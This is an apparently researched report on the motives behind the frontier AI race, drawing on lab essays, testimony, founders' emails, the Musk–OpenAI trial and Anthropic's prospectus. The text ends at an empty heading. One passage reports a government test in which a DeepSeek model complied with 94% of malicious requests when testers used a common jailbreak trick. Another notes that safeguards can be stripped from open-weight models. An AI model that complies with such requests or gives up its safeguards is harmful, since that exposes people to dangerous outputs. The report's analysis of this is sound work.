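# What drives the frontier AI race: evidence on geopolitical, commercial and prestige motives

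## What could drive an AI race, and how can the drivers be told apart?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the few companies that build them. These companies compete to build better models, and the governments of the United States and China each want their own country to lead. Even some of the people setting the pace say it is too fast. Some observers attribute the pace to rivalry between the two countries, others to money, and others to the wish to be first. This disagreement matters for policy because an agreement that removes one driver may leave the others in place.

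### The racers

In this field, a lab is a company, or a division of one, that trains frontier models. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit and has since restructured into a for-profit business. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reported that OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from the statement with that restructuring. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, grew out of OpenAI. Its founders left because the pace there alarmed them, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose.

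Google DeepMind is Google's AI division, and Meta owns Facebook and Instagram. Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, Google and Meta can pay for AI out of large advertising businesses. xAI, Elon Musk's lab, is now part of his rocket company SpaceX, and observers disagree about whether xAI is still at the frontier.

The chief executives of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu AI, three of the best-known Chinese labs, have said they want to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The labs have far less money to pursue it than OpenAI does. When Transformer compared Zhipu with OpenAI, Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, including its stock market listing, while OpenAI had taken $13 billion from Microsoft alone. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes Chinese developers' different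 priorities to industry constraints and Beijing's policy focus.

Governments are these companies' customers, sponsors and regulators. The American government also imposes export controls, here meaning limits on selling advanced chips to China. Its 2025 AI Action Plan opens by declaring a race for "global dominance". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump's summary: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In 2017, China's State Council had already set the goal of China becoming a world leader in AI by 2030.

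### Three motives

The geopolitical motive is the wish for one's own country or bloc to lead in AI, for security or power. For example, Anthropic wrote in a policy paper on AI leadership in 2028 that the United States and its allies might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if they stopped Chinese labs from evading export controls and from copying American models by training on their outputs.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) distinguishes a strong and a weak form of this motive. In the strong form, people see a winner-take-all contest, in which a country that comes second to superintelligence ends up strategically subordinate to the winner. In the weak form, they see a standard technological race, in which countries try to stay competitive for ordinary economic and strategic reasons. The strong form justifies far more hurry. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung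 and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a race needs a defined finish, and that there is no such thing as a GDP race. They also argue that losing is much less frightening unless the first to arrive gains lasting dominance.

The commercial motive is the desire for revenue, customers, investment or market position, or the fear of losing them. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) describes a handful of companies racing "to win market share and attract investor cash", and notes that Anthropic was advertising a potential market of $30 trillion while preparing to go public. Part of this motive is independent of racing, because a lab with no competitors would still want the revenue, though it could wait longer to collect it.

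The prestige motive is the wish for recognition as first or best, beyond any money or power that recognition brings. A lab acts on this motive if it rushes out a result a few days early to get the credit, when waiting would have lost it no customers and its country no advantage. Graham Webster, a Stanford researcher interviewed by Transformer, calls the American pursuit of AGI "a heroic narrative" about one lab crossing a frontier on behalf of humanity. Countries can want this kind of recognition too. Liu and Widder (2026), in *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*, recall that within days of a DeepSeek release in January 2025, the Senate's Democratic leader was relaying talk of a "Sputnik moment", a reference to the Soviet satellite of 1957. The phrase expresses both wounded pride and fear for national security, and nobody can measure how much of each. Prestige is the hardest of the motives to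 observe because recognition nearly always brings money or power as well.

### The belief that "better us than them"

Many people at the labs would reject all three descriptions. They say that someone will build very powerful AI in any case, and that the world is safer if careful people do it. Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company was founded because a lab that worked responsibly could make the overall risk lower than if it did not exist. OpenAI's 2018 Charter similarly holds that the company must be at the cutting edge of capabilities to affect how AGI turns out, because advocacy alone would not be enough.

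The belief may well be sincere, and it differs from the motives because a person can hold it without wanting money, national power or fame. It makes worry about AI a reason to keep up, but only while less careful rivals exist. It also combines easily with each motive. The rival can be an authoritarian state or a competing company, revenue pays for staying at the frontier, and it is flattering to think one's own lab is the responsible one.

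Amodei wants rivals to copy good practices, which he calls a race to the top. He denies that his strategy means rushing to build safe AI before others build the unsafe kind. But he concedes that a race to the top works better for the company in the lead, and that leading "also accelerates the field". *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further. It claims that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that the company would not push the frontier, and then released models that the company described as doing so. An outsider may not be able to tell whether a lab is racing reluctantly or eagerly.

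Different motives should lead to different behaviour when a careful rival pulls ahead. Someone who cares only about safety should then stop competing and help the rival. OpenAI's Charter promised that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to AGI first, the company would "stop competing with and start assisting" it, typically once that project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) restated the company's commitments in April 2026 but left out this promise, as Euronews (2026) pointed out. The omission is weak evidence about motive, because the Charter left the details to case-by-case agreements and nobody had ever invoked the promise.

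### Joint projects and the vanished rival

Acting on the Charter's promise would have created a small joint project. A joint project is a single programme that builds frontier AI for several firms, several states or both, in place of separate efforts. Proposals for such projects range from a national programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to an international monopoly like the one American planners proposed for atomic energy in 1946.

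What a joint project would achieve depends on why its members were racing. If the American labs merged, they would no longer compete with one another for customers. The merged programme could take more time if that competition had set the pace, but if fear of China had set it, the programme would have as much reason to hurry as before, and more chips in one place. A Chinese-American project would address that fear, but it would do little about commercial pressure if private labs outside it kept selling models. Sharing the credit might weaken the prestige motive, or countries might start competing to lead the project.

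One way to tell the drivers apart is to imagine that one rival vanished and ask how much the others would slow down. The slowdown would measure the race pressure from that rival, meaning the incentive to go faster or take less care because the rival might get ahead. If every rival vanished, a developer's remaining speed would come from other reasons, such as curiosity, monopoly profits or the wish to cure diseases sooner.

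*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of a race in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a capability at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its project then succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is "enmity", or how much it minds losing to another team.

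Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. Cutting safety by a small amount *ε* raises a team's chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. The cut also adds a disaster risk of *ε* to the cases the team would have won anyway, which are one in *n*. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives

*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*),

or full safety where this exceeds 1. With *μ* and *e* both at 1, five teams each choose a safety level of 0.20. Take one team away and the rest move only to 0.25. Keep all five but halve their enmity, and safety rises to 0.40. In a crowded race, then, the disappearance of one rival may matter less than how much the others mind losing.

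The three motives enter this model through *e*, which is too simple for the purpose because it gives every team the same enmity towards every other. An American lab may mind losing to a Chinese lab far more, or far less, than losing to another American one. Armstrong and colleagues mention unequal enmities as a possible refinement. Their result also depends on what teams know. When each team knows only its own capability, adding a competitor can sometimes make the race safer.

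The disappearance of a real rival would also have other effects. DeepSeek publishes open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, so its disappearance would remove a cheap competitor to American labs as well as a foreign one. If OpenAI disappeared, its customers, researchers and chips would go to the remaining labs, which might speed up for that reason alone. Nobody can run the experiment, so the evidence has to come from behaviour that differs depending on the motive. The table lists the behaviour to expect from a lab, or a government backing it, if a single motive dominated.

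| Conduct | Mainly geopolitical | Mainly commercial | Mainly prestige |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | Follows estimates of the foreign rival's strength, and continues without prospect of private profit | Follows expected revenue and investors' mood | Favours record-setting models and famous researchers, even where cheaper models would sell as well |
| Release timing | The strongest models stay secret or go to the government first | Launches follow customers' needs, competitors' launches and fundraising | Announcements come early, sometimes before a usable product |
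| A foreign rival catches up | Sharp acceleration, with calls for export controls | A response only if the rival takes customers or pushes down prices | A response if the rival takes the record or the headlines |
| A domestic rival catches up | Little concern, perhaps even relief | Price cuts, faster launches, bidding for staff | A hurried answer, even where no sales are at stake |
| Others offer to slow | Acceptance only if the foreign rival slows too and others can verify it | Acceptance if competitors for the same customers slow, or if disaster threatens profits | Acceptance by whoever is ahead, reluctance from those behind |

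*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows why the last row is not a test of public spirit. It models two firms that care only about profit. At every moment, each firm chooses how fast to increase its capability, from zero to full speed. A safety threshold, which represents progress in safety research and institutional readiness, rises steadily but more slowly than full speed. A firm earns more as its own capability grows and less as its rival's does. Once the more capable firm is past the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good.

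When that risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium, meaning the only pattern in which neither firm would gain by changing course alone. At moderate risk, racing and pacing (deliberately slowing development without stopping it) are both equilibria. At high risk, only pacing is. A purely commercial lab may therefore sincerely offer to slow down, so the offers that rival labs made in 2026 are not by themselves evidence against the commercial explanation. Pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities until release, because a firm that cheats then builds a larger lead before anyone reacts.

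The rows on catching up have a similar weakness. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a two-person race in which unsafe development brought faster progress. Players who fell behind chose it more often, and their choices varied with the state of the race rather than with the level of risk or their own attitude to risk. None of them had a real company or country to defend. A lab that cuts corners when it is behind is under race pressure, but we can't tell from that alone which motive makes it respond to the pressure.

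### Three obstacles to inference

An actor's stated motive, the reason it gives for its conduct, depends on who is listening. In 2017, according to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restrictions on American innovation would cause the country to fall behind China. Two years earlier, he had jogged around Tiananmen Square while courting the Chinese government. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) documents how politicians in both the United States and China use the same argument against regulation.

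People sometimes give a reason for a decision only after it has been made. President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI on the day DeepSeek released its R1 model. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said that R1 proved the revocation right, but R1 is very unlikely to have caused it. None of this shows that the speakers were lying. A Transformer article arguing that the industry has overstated the race acknowledges that some people who tell this story believe it. An argument can be both useful and sincere, so statements to officials need checking against what the same people tell investors, colleagues and courts.

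The motives also overlap, since a technical lead brings money, security and recognition together. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, promises in a single sentence that coordinated pacing would gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". Researchers also often combine the motives. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which reports a survey of 272 experts, defines competitive dynamics as developers or "state-like actors" racing for "strategic or economic advantage". The experts' answers about that risk therefore cannot be used to separate the effect of rivalry with China from that of the stock market.

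To get around this, we can look for cases where the motives favor different actions, and infer an actor's motive from what it does. Chip exports look like a promising case, because selling chips to China earns money but may strengthen a rival state. Nvidia, the chip designer, calls export controls "misguided" and says that America wins by sharing its technology. Nvidia sells that technology, so its commercial interest and its geopolitical argument favor the same policy. Anthropic wants the controls tightened, which could reflect either a geopolitical or a commercial motive, since it sells no chips and the controls hold back companies that compete with it. Support for export controls would be stronger evidence of a geopolitical motive if it came from a company that lost money by them.

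The last obstacle is that geopolitical, commercial and prestige motives may combine in different ways, and it remains even if everyone tells the truth and the motives can be cleanly separated. Their effects may add up, so that removing any one motive slows a lab somewhat. Or each may be enough alone, in which case the lab goes as fast as its strongest motive pushes it, and removing a weaker one changes nothing. A physical limit has the same effect, because a lab that already uses every chip it can buy will not use fewer if its motives weaken slightly.

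An American lab could face both Chinese and domestic rivals, only Chinese rivals, only domestic rivals, or neither. If the two pressures add up, removing either one slows the lab. If either is enough on its own to sustain the lab's pace, the lab slows only when both are gone. In that case, someone who saw no change after one set of rivals disappeared might wrongly conclude that the motive tied to it, whether geopolitical or commercial, had never mattered. A joint project that covered only one of the two rivalries could likewise fail to slow anyone, even though a slowdown required ending both.

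## What reasons do AI company leaders give in public?

Leaders of American AI companies usually point to China when they explain in public why their country must move fast. Anthropic and OpenAI have made this case at length in essays, testimony and submissions to the government. Both companies fear an authoritarian lead but ask for different policies. Most of the policies each company requests would also help its business.

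### Anthropic's case

Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) is mostly about the good that AI could do in medicine and economic development. On geopolitics, Amodei says he sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy, since it seems likely to improve propaganda and surveillance. He concludes that democracies need the upper hand when powerful AI arrives, and proposes an "entente strategy" in which a coalition of democracies would secure the supply chain for AI, scale up quickly, and keep chips and chip-making equipment from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and would share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it, until even its rivals preferred to stop competing.

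Three months later, DeepSeek came close to American performance at a lower cost, which seemed to undercut the plan. Amodei replied in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, estimating that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold a year. He counted another factor of two because DeepSeek's V3 was weaker than the previous year's American models, so a cost eight times lower would have been on trend. He argued that labs spend such savings on smarter models, so chips matter as much as before. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips, worth around $1 billion. AI smarter than almost all humans would need millions of chips, he wrote, and smugglers would struggle to hide purchases of $10 billion or more.

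If China got the chips anyway, Amodei expected a "bipolar" world, in which China might pull ahead by putting more of its talent and money into military uses of AI. If China didn't get them, he expected that only the United States and its allies would have the most capable AI, at least for a time. He thought they might then make their lead last through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable ones.

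In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei writes that he fears autocracies with powerful AI because autocrats would no longer need people, who sometimes refuse, to carry out their orders. He argues that only countries with comparable AI could defend themselves. He calls the idea of stopping or substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable", because authoritarian countries would continue if democracies stopped. But he thinks denying China chips for a few years would let democracies slow down slightly, giving them a buffer they could "spend" on building AI more carefully.

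Anthropic's *2028* (2026), the policy paper that aims for a lead of 12 to 24 months, cites an estimate that Huawei would produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. According to Anthropic, Chinese labs keep up through smuggled chips, foreign data centres and distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. The company also argues that if Chinese labs catch up, firms in both countries will feel more pressure to release models without careful testing, and governments will hesitate to regulate them.

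A month later, in June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared a nation three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. Amodei again asked for tighter export controls and a coalition of democracies. But he also asked for mandatory outside testing of frontier models and for government power to block their release, which could slow Anthropic itself. The same fear of China that accompanied a call to scale quickly in 2024 now accompanied a call for legal limits, some months before Amodei proposed coordinated pacing.

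### OpenAI's case

Sam Altman gave OpenAI's reasons in a Washington Post op-ed in July 2024. *Sam Altman issues call to arms* (Ma, 2024) reports that he presented a choice between democratic and authoritarian AI, with "no third option". He predicted that authoritarian governments, if they took the lead, would force companies to hand over user data and would develop new cyberweapons. He asked for better security, many more data centres and power plants, clear rules on exports and foreign investment, and new international institutions. *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race* (Axios, 2024) quotes his two models for such an institution, the International Atomic Energy Agency and ICANN, which coordinates internet addresses. OpenAI would have benefited directly from the data centres and power plants, though an inspectorate like the atomic agency might have constrained it.

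In March 2025, OpenAI sent the Trump administration a submission for its forthcoming AI Action Plan. In it, Lehane (2025), the company's head of global affairs, listed four Chinese advantages, two of which came from laws in democratic countries. He argued that state AI laws bind American companies but are harder to enforce against Chinese ones, and that copyright law restrains American labs while Chinese labs train on whatever they can get. By this reasoning, almost any rule that burdens an American lab helps China. OpenAI therefore asked the federal government to override state laws on frontier models, protect training on copyrighted work as fair use, support investment in data centres and buy AI faster.

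Lehane wrote that if Chinese developers had unfettered access to data and American ones lacked fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over". He did not estimate how much paying for data would slow American labs. At the time, OpenAI was defending itself against copyright suits from newspapers and authors. He also proposed viewing export policy through "a commercial growth lens", and divided the world into a total and a serviceable addressable market, terms companies commonly use when pitching to investors. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* notes that OpenAI and Meta both cited DeepSeek to support policies they had lobbied for before DeepSeek was widely known.

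Two months later, Altman told a Senate committee that American-led AI must prevail over authoritarian AI (Altman, 2025, *Testimony of Sam Altman*). He promoted Stargate, a $500 billion data centre project, and a scheme for foreign governments to invest in Stargate in return for help with their own data centres. He also told the senators that requiring developers to vet their systems before release would be "disastrous", and called for regulation "that does not slow us down" (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Transcript*). He had welcomed regulation at a Senate hearing two years earlier, when the president favoured it.

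### Who would gain

The table lists who each text was for, what it asked for and how the company would benefit.

| Text | Main audience | Main requests | Gain to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Machines of Loving Grace*, October 2024 | General readers | A coalition of democracies, fast scaling, fewer chips for rivals | Large: more support for its business, weaker foreign competitors |
| *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, January 2025 | People following the debate on chip policy | Well-enforced controls, including a ban on Nvidia's H20 chip | Indirect: weaker foreign competitors |
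| *The Adolescence of Technology*, January 2026 | General readers | No chip sales to China, transparency laws for labs | Mixed: the laws would bind Anthropic too |
| *2028*, May 2026 | American policymakers | Tighter chip controls, action against distillation, promotion of American AI abroad | Large: protection from copying, and more customers |
| *Policy on the AI Exponential*, June 2026 | American policymakers | Mandatory testing, power to block releases, tighter chip controls | Mixed: the government could block Anthropic's own models |
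| Altman's op-ed, July 2024 | Newspaper readers and Washington | Security, infrastructure, export rules, international institutions | Large from infrastructure, uncertain from the institutions |
| Lehane's submission, March 2025 | The White House | Relief from state laws, fair use, infrastructure, government purchases | Large: lower costs and a new customer |
| Altman's testimony, May 2025 | Senators | More infrastructure, light regulation | Large: support for Stargate and fewer delays |

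Few of these requests would cost the company making them anything. OpenAI's 2025 requests would have cost it little. Anthropic's testing proposal would cost it something, although strict tests might burden less prepared competitors more. Chhabra (2025), testifying to senators for Anthropic, cited the company's decision in September 2025 to stop serving companies majority-owned by entities in China or other restricted regions, wherever those companies operate. Anthropic gave up revenue, but the decision also made distillation harder, so the company's motive may have been partly commercial.

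### Leaders who see China differently

Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, also wants American leadership but draws the opposite conclusion about chips. In May 2025 he called the export controls a failure, saying they had taken away much of Nvidia's Chinese market and pushed Chinese firms to develop their own chips. That November he told the Financial Times that China was going to win the AI race, but he soon softened the remark. In January 2026, as President Trump was clearing the way for Nvidia to sell its H200 chips in China, Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* quoted Amodei comparing such sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

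Mark Zuckerberg has cited China in arguing for open-weight models. In an open letter in July 2024, he wrote that closing American models would put the United States at a disadvantage and would not keep the models from China, whose spies could steal them. Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so giving models away costs it far less than it would cost a lab that sells access to them. Anthropic, which sells access, warns that anyone can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model.

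Elon Musk has described China as a possible partner. In July 2023, the month he announced xAI, he told two members of Congress that Beijing was interested in international rules for AI. He also acknowledged his business interests in China, where Tesla has a large factory.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that Chinese models might be only months behind. Yet he has argued for international cooperation, including a shared research centre for AGI modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. Google's lobbying was more conventional. Silicon Republic's *US AI Action Plan* (2025) reported that the company joined OpenAI in asking the White House for looser copyright rules. Of the four leaders' views, those of Hassabis are the hardest to explain by what his company sells, as the other three take positions on China that suit their businesses.

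### The same speakers before different audiences

In 2024 and 2025, Altman mentioned China more to the public than to officials. He told both audiences that infrastructure is "destiny", but his newspaper op-ed cited China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, while his written Senate testimony never named China. In his spoken opening he talked about ChatGPT's users, a data centre in Texas and his boyhood computer. This is the opposite of what we would expect if he used China mainly to persuade officials. However, he hardly needed to bring up the rivalry at the hearing, which was called "Winning the AI Race". In Lima-Strong's transcript, the committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, opens it by saying that America has to beat China.

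OpenAI described the American lead in more alarming terms to officials than to the public. In a submission asking the White House for help, Lehane warned that the lead was "not wide and is narrowing". FOX Business' *OpenAI lays out key proposals for Trump admin AI Action Plan* reports that he believed the United States was winning on talent and chips, though China was making rapid progress on energy. These statements could both be true, because a country can have better talent and chips and still see its lead shrink.

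Amodei's comments on Chinese competition also depend on the setting. Anthropic told policymakers in May 2026 that Chinese labs were "not far behind" in the intelligence of their models. TBPN Digest's *Dario Amodei at Davos* (2026), an unofficial summary, quotes him as saying at the World Economic Forum four months earlier that Anthropic had "almost never lost a deal" to a Chinese competitor. These statements are also compatible, because businesses may avoid a capable Chinese model out of concern for their data. But if Amodei is right about the deals, Chinese labs put little direct commercial pressure on Anthropic, and any hurry to win business customers must come mostly from American competitors.

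### Does a democratic lead require speed?

A country can extend its lead by speeding up or by slowing its rival down. Amodei's 2024 plan was to do both, while in his January 2026 essay he relied on export controls to make room for more caution. The option of slowing a rival is the main argument against the view that fear of China must lead to faster development.

How much time for caution the controls would give American labs depends on the size of their lead. If the labs are 18 months ahead and officials consider a six-month lead sufficient, they could take up to 12 extra months, provided that China did not speed up. If they are only six months ahead, they could take no extra time. In May 2026, Anthropic put the lead at several months or more, so by its own estimate the case for caution depends heavily on better controls. Neither Amodei nor Anthropic says how small a lead would be safe.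 In the future that Anthropic hopes for, the lead is still growing in 2028, but any lab that slows down to be cautious shrinks it.

Anthropic's account of distillation also weakens the case for speed. If Chinese labs stay six months behind American labs by copying their models, faster American progress gives them better models to copy. Doubling American speed would double the gap in capability, but the Chinese labs would still be six months behind, and both countries would reach dangerous capabilities sooner. Speed matters more if Chinese labs progress independently, because each month of American delay then shortens the lead by a month. It matters most if recursive self-improvement lets whoever starts it first gain a permanent lead, as Amodei fears. Even then, the leader only has to stay far enough ahead to start first, which may require less than full speed.

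Critics doubt that export controls can hold China back for long. Pearls and Irritations' *The China AI panic misses what history keeps teaching us* argues that technology bans rarely slow China and often speed it up. An issue brief by ICLE, an American law and economics centre, argues more moderately that the controls slowed China's most advanced chipmaking but did not stop it. Anthropic replies that China launched its big chip programmes years before the controls, so it would have sought independence anyway. But it concedes that enforcement has large gaps. Prosecutors charged three people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China, and the controls do not stop Chinese companies from renting chips in foreign data centres.

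Even perfect export controls on China would leave American labs competing with each other. A lab that used the American lead for extra testing would lose ground to domestic competitors that did not. Amodei wants common standards and regulation to manage this competition. Lockwood's notes on *The Adolescence of Technology* quote Amodei as expecting the commercial race to "only continue to heat up" and calling legislation the only solution. Amodei blames the lack of restraint on money, writing that AI could earn trillions of dollars a year and that the political influence of such sums makes even the simplest measures difficult to get adopted.

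### Have they shown that a Chinese lead is dangerous?

Anthropic gives concrete evidence about how the Chinese government and Chinese labs behave now. It cites surveillance in Xinjiang and military purchases of DeepSeek's models, and reports that only 3 of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results. In a test by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. This evidence supports fears of harsher repression inside China and of dangerous models in circulation, but it doesn't show that a Chinese lead would let Beijing dominate other countries. For that claim, Anthropic and Amodei rely on analogies, such as the Marines and the swordsmen, and on predictions about what powerful AI could do.

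Amodei writes that nuclear weapons might still deter a country with superior AI, but that the stakes are too high to count on it. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark calls the entente strategy "fundamentally flawed" and contrary to American security interests. He argues that nobody knows how to control AI that powerful, so whoever built it first would lose along with everyone else. Amodei also takes loss of control seriously and admits that careful development is in "genuine tension" with staying ahead of autocracies. He and Tegmark disagree about whether labs can learn to control such systems while racing, and evidence about China cannot settle that question.

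Amodei also claims that authoritarian countries would keep going if democracies stopped. He infers this from the value of AI and the fact that no agreement could be enforced. A reader commenting on blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's review, *On The Adolescence of Technology*, asked what evidence would cause China to stop and how Amodei could find it. Amodei does think, though, that countries might agree on limits to prevent AI-assisted biological attacks, since even dictatorships do not want them. If he is right, Beijing's willingness to slow down depends partly on how dangerous it thinks AI is, and new evidence could change its view.

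## Do court records and investor filings give the same reasons?

In the emails that have become public, OpenAI's founders wrote far more about beating Google than about beating China. In its share sale prospectus, Anthropic presented China mostly as a source of legal and commercial trouble. Neither kind of document is neutral, because lawyers chose which of OpenAI's emails to publicise and securities law determines much of what a company tells investors.

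### The rival in the founders' emails

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI whatever anyone did, so he thought it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind the year before. Altman suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI". Its technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit, and its staff would earn start-up-style pay if it worked.

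The project became OpenAI. Musk and the company later fought in court, and both released old emails. The table lists nine of the best-known exchanges about how and why to compete. Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, who appear in the table, were also co-founders.

| Date | Writer | Rival named | Argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2015 | Altman | Google | Someone else should build AI first |
| June 2015 | Altman | None | Create the first general AI, use it to empower individuals, treat safety as a basic requirement |
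| November 2015 | Musk | Google, Facebook | Announce $1 billion in funding, because $100 million would sound hopeless beside their spending |
| December 2015 | Altman | DeepMind | Raise salaries before DeepMind makes counteroffers |
| February 2016 | Musk | DeepMind | Pay whatever the best researchers cost, or lose |
| July 2017 | Musk, Brockman | China | China will try to obtain OpenAI's work; move to a for-profit company, and eventually a government project |
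| September 2017 | Sutskever, Brockman | DeepMind | Avoid an "AGI dictatorship", whether under DeepMind's Demis Hassabis or under Musk |
| February 2018 | Musk | Google | Attach OpenAI to Tesla, the only path with any hope of matching Google |
| December 2018 | Musk | Google, DeepMind | Find billions of dollars a year immediately, or forget it |

Seven of the nine emails mention Google or DeepMind, and one mentions China. These emails are famous, so they aren't a random sample. But the two sides were arguing about money and broken promises, so neither had an obvious reason to hold back emails about China.

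In 2015 Altman wanted a Manhattan Project to get ahead of Google, and by 2017, according to the New Yorker, he was telling intelligence officials that China had one. A cynical explanation is that he picked the rival to suit the listener, but the founders' worries may also have followed the news. The July 2017 exchange began with an article about China's new plan to lead the world in AI, and few people in 2015 thought a Chinese lab was close to the frontier. Either way, fear of China does little to explain OpenAI's hurry in its first two years.

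In its launch announcement in December 2015, OpenAI wrote of putting a good outcome for everyone ahead of self-interest and left out the wish to beat Google. Outsiders took its policy of sharing research for a principle. A few weeks after the launch, Sutskever wrote to his co-founders that sharing was the right strategy for the time being, partly because it helped recruitment, and that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. Musk agreed.

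### Money and control

By the summer of 2017, OpenAI's founders had concluded that a nonprofit could not raise enough money for the computing power they needed. They then argued over who would own and run a for-profit company. OpenAI says that Musk demanded majority ownership and the job of chief executive, and that he said he needed $80 billion for a city on Mars.

In an email, Sutskever and Brockman objected that Musk's terms could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They also asked Altman why he cared so much about becoming chief executive, and whether AGI was truly his primary motivation. Musk replied that he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying, and he left in 2018.

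Brockman also kept a journal, in which he asked himself what would take him to $1 billion and wrote that it would be wrong to take the nonprofit away from Musk. He was writing for himself, so he wasn't tailoring his reasons to an audience. But a line in a journal may record a passing thought, and Musk's lawyers picked out the most damaging lines.

The emails suggest that OpenAI's commercial motive grew partly out of the race. The founders wanted to keep up with Google, but that required more money than donors would give, so they chose a for-profit structure that gave them and their investors a stake in revenue. The commercial motive is no weaker today because of this origin, since a lab that has taken investors' money would still owe them a return if the original rival disappeared.

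The quarrel over control fits none of the three motives well. Sutskever and Brockman feared what one person might do with AGI, and they feared this of a colleague as readily as of a competitor. This is the "better us than them" belief, with "us" meaning a very small group. Merging labs would not remove this fear, because people who distrusted one another would then be in the same organisation.

### What the trial added

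The trial opened in Oakland, California, on 27 April 2026, according to Scripps News. Musk, who had put $38 million into OpenAI, accused Altman and Brockman of turning it into a moneymaking business without his knowledge. He sought $150 billion in damages for a charitable trust and asked the court to undo the for-profit structure, Fortune (2026) reported.

Musk lost his lawsuit against OpenAI on 18 May. After 11 days of testimony and arguments, the jury deliberated for less than two hours and unanimously found that he had sued too late, according to Fox Business' *Federal jury delivers verdict on Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the nine jurors had only an advisory role, but the judge adopted their verdict and dismissed Musk's claims.

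Because the deadline decided the case, the jurors never reached the questions that bear on motive. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* notes that these included whether the co-founders broke promises to Musk in order to pursue a commercial path and enrich themselves. The verdict is therefore not evidence of whether OpenAI's leaders acted for the mission or whether Musk was right about them.

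Musk's motives came under the same suspicion. He wanted the jury to hear that AI might kill everyone. OpenAI's lawyers replied that he was using the courts to slow a competitor of xAI. He denied this, but The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* comments that the timing of his filings did little to dispel the idea. According to SFist (2026), the trial also exposed text messages in which Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, both competitors of OpenAI, were apparently conspiring against it. The messages make a commercial motive more plausible, but Musk was writing anxiously about DeepMind years before he had an AI company to protect.

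### Anthropic's prospectus: who would be able to demand speed

Before a company first sells shares to the American public, it must file a registration statement, called an S-1, that includes its prospectus. Anthropic filed its S-1 on 26 October 2026, and its shares began trading on 19 November. McQue (2026), in *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, reports critics' view that public ownership will test the company's promise to put safety ahead of commercial success.

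Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says on its cover that the company's purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance that purpose against its stockholders' financial interests and the interests of people its conduct affects. The statement of purpose doesn't mention the United States or democracy.

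Ordinary shareholders will have little say in how Anthropic strikes the balance. A company controlled by the seven co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, generally elects a majority of the board. Investors who want more speed cannot force it by voting, but they can sell their shares, which would make it harder for Anthropic to raise money and to attract staff with stock. If Anthropic hurries for commercial reasons after the share sale, it will be because its founders chose to or judged that they could not raise enough capital otherwise.

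### Competitors and China in the prospectus

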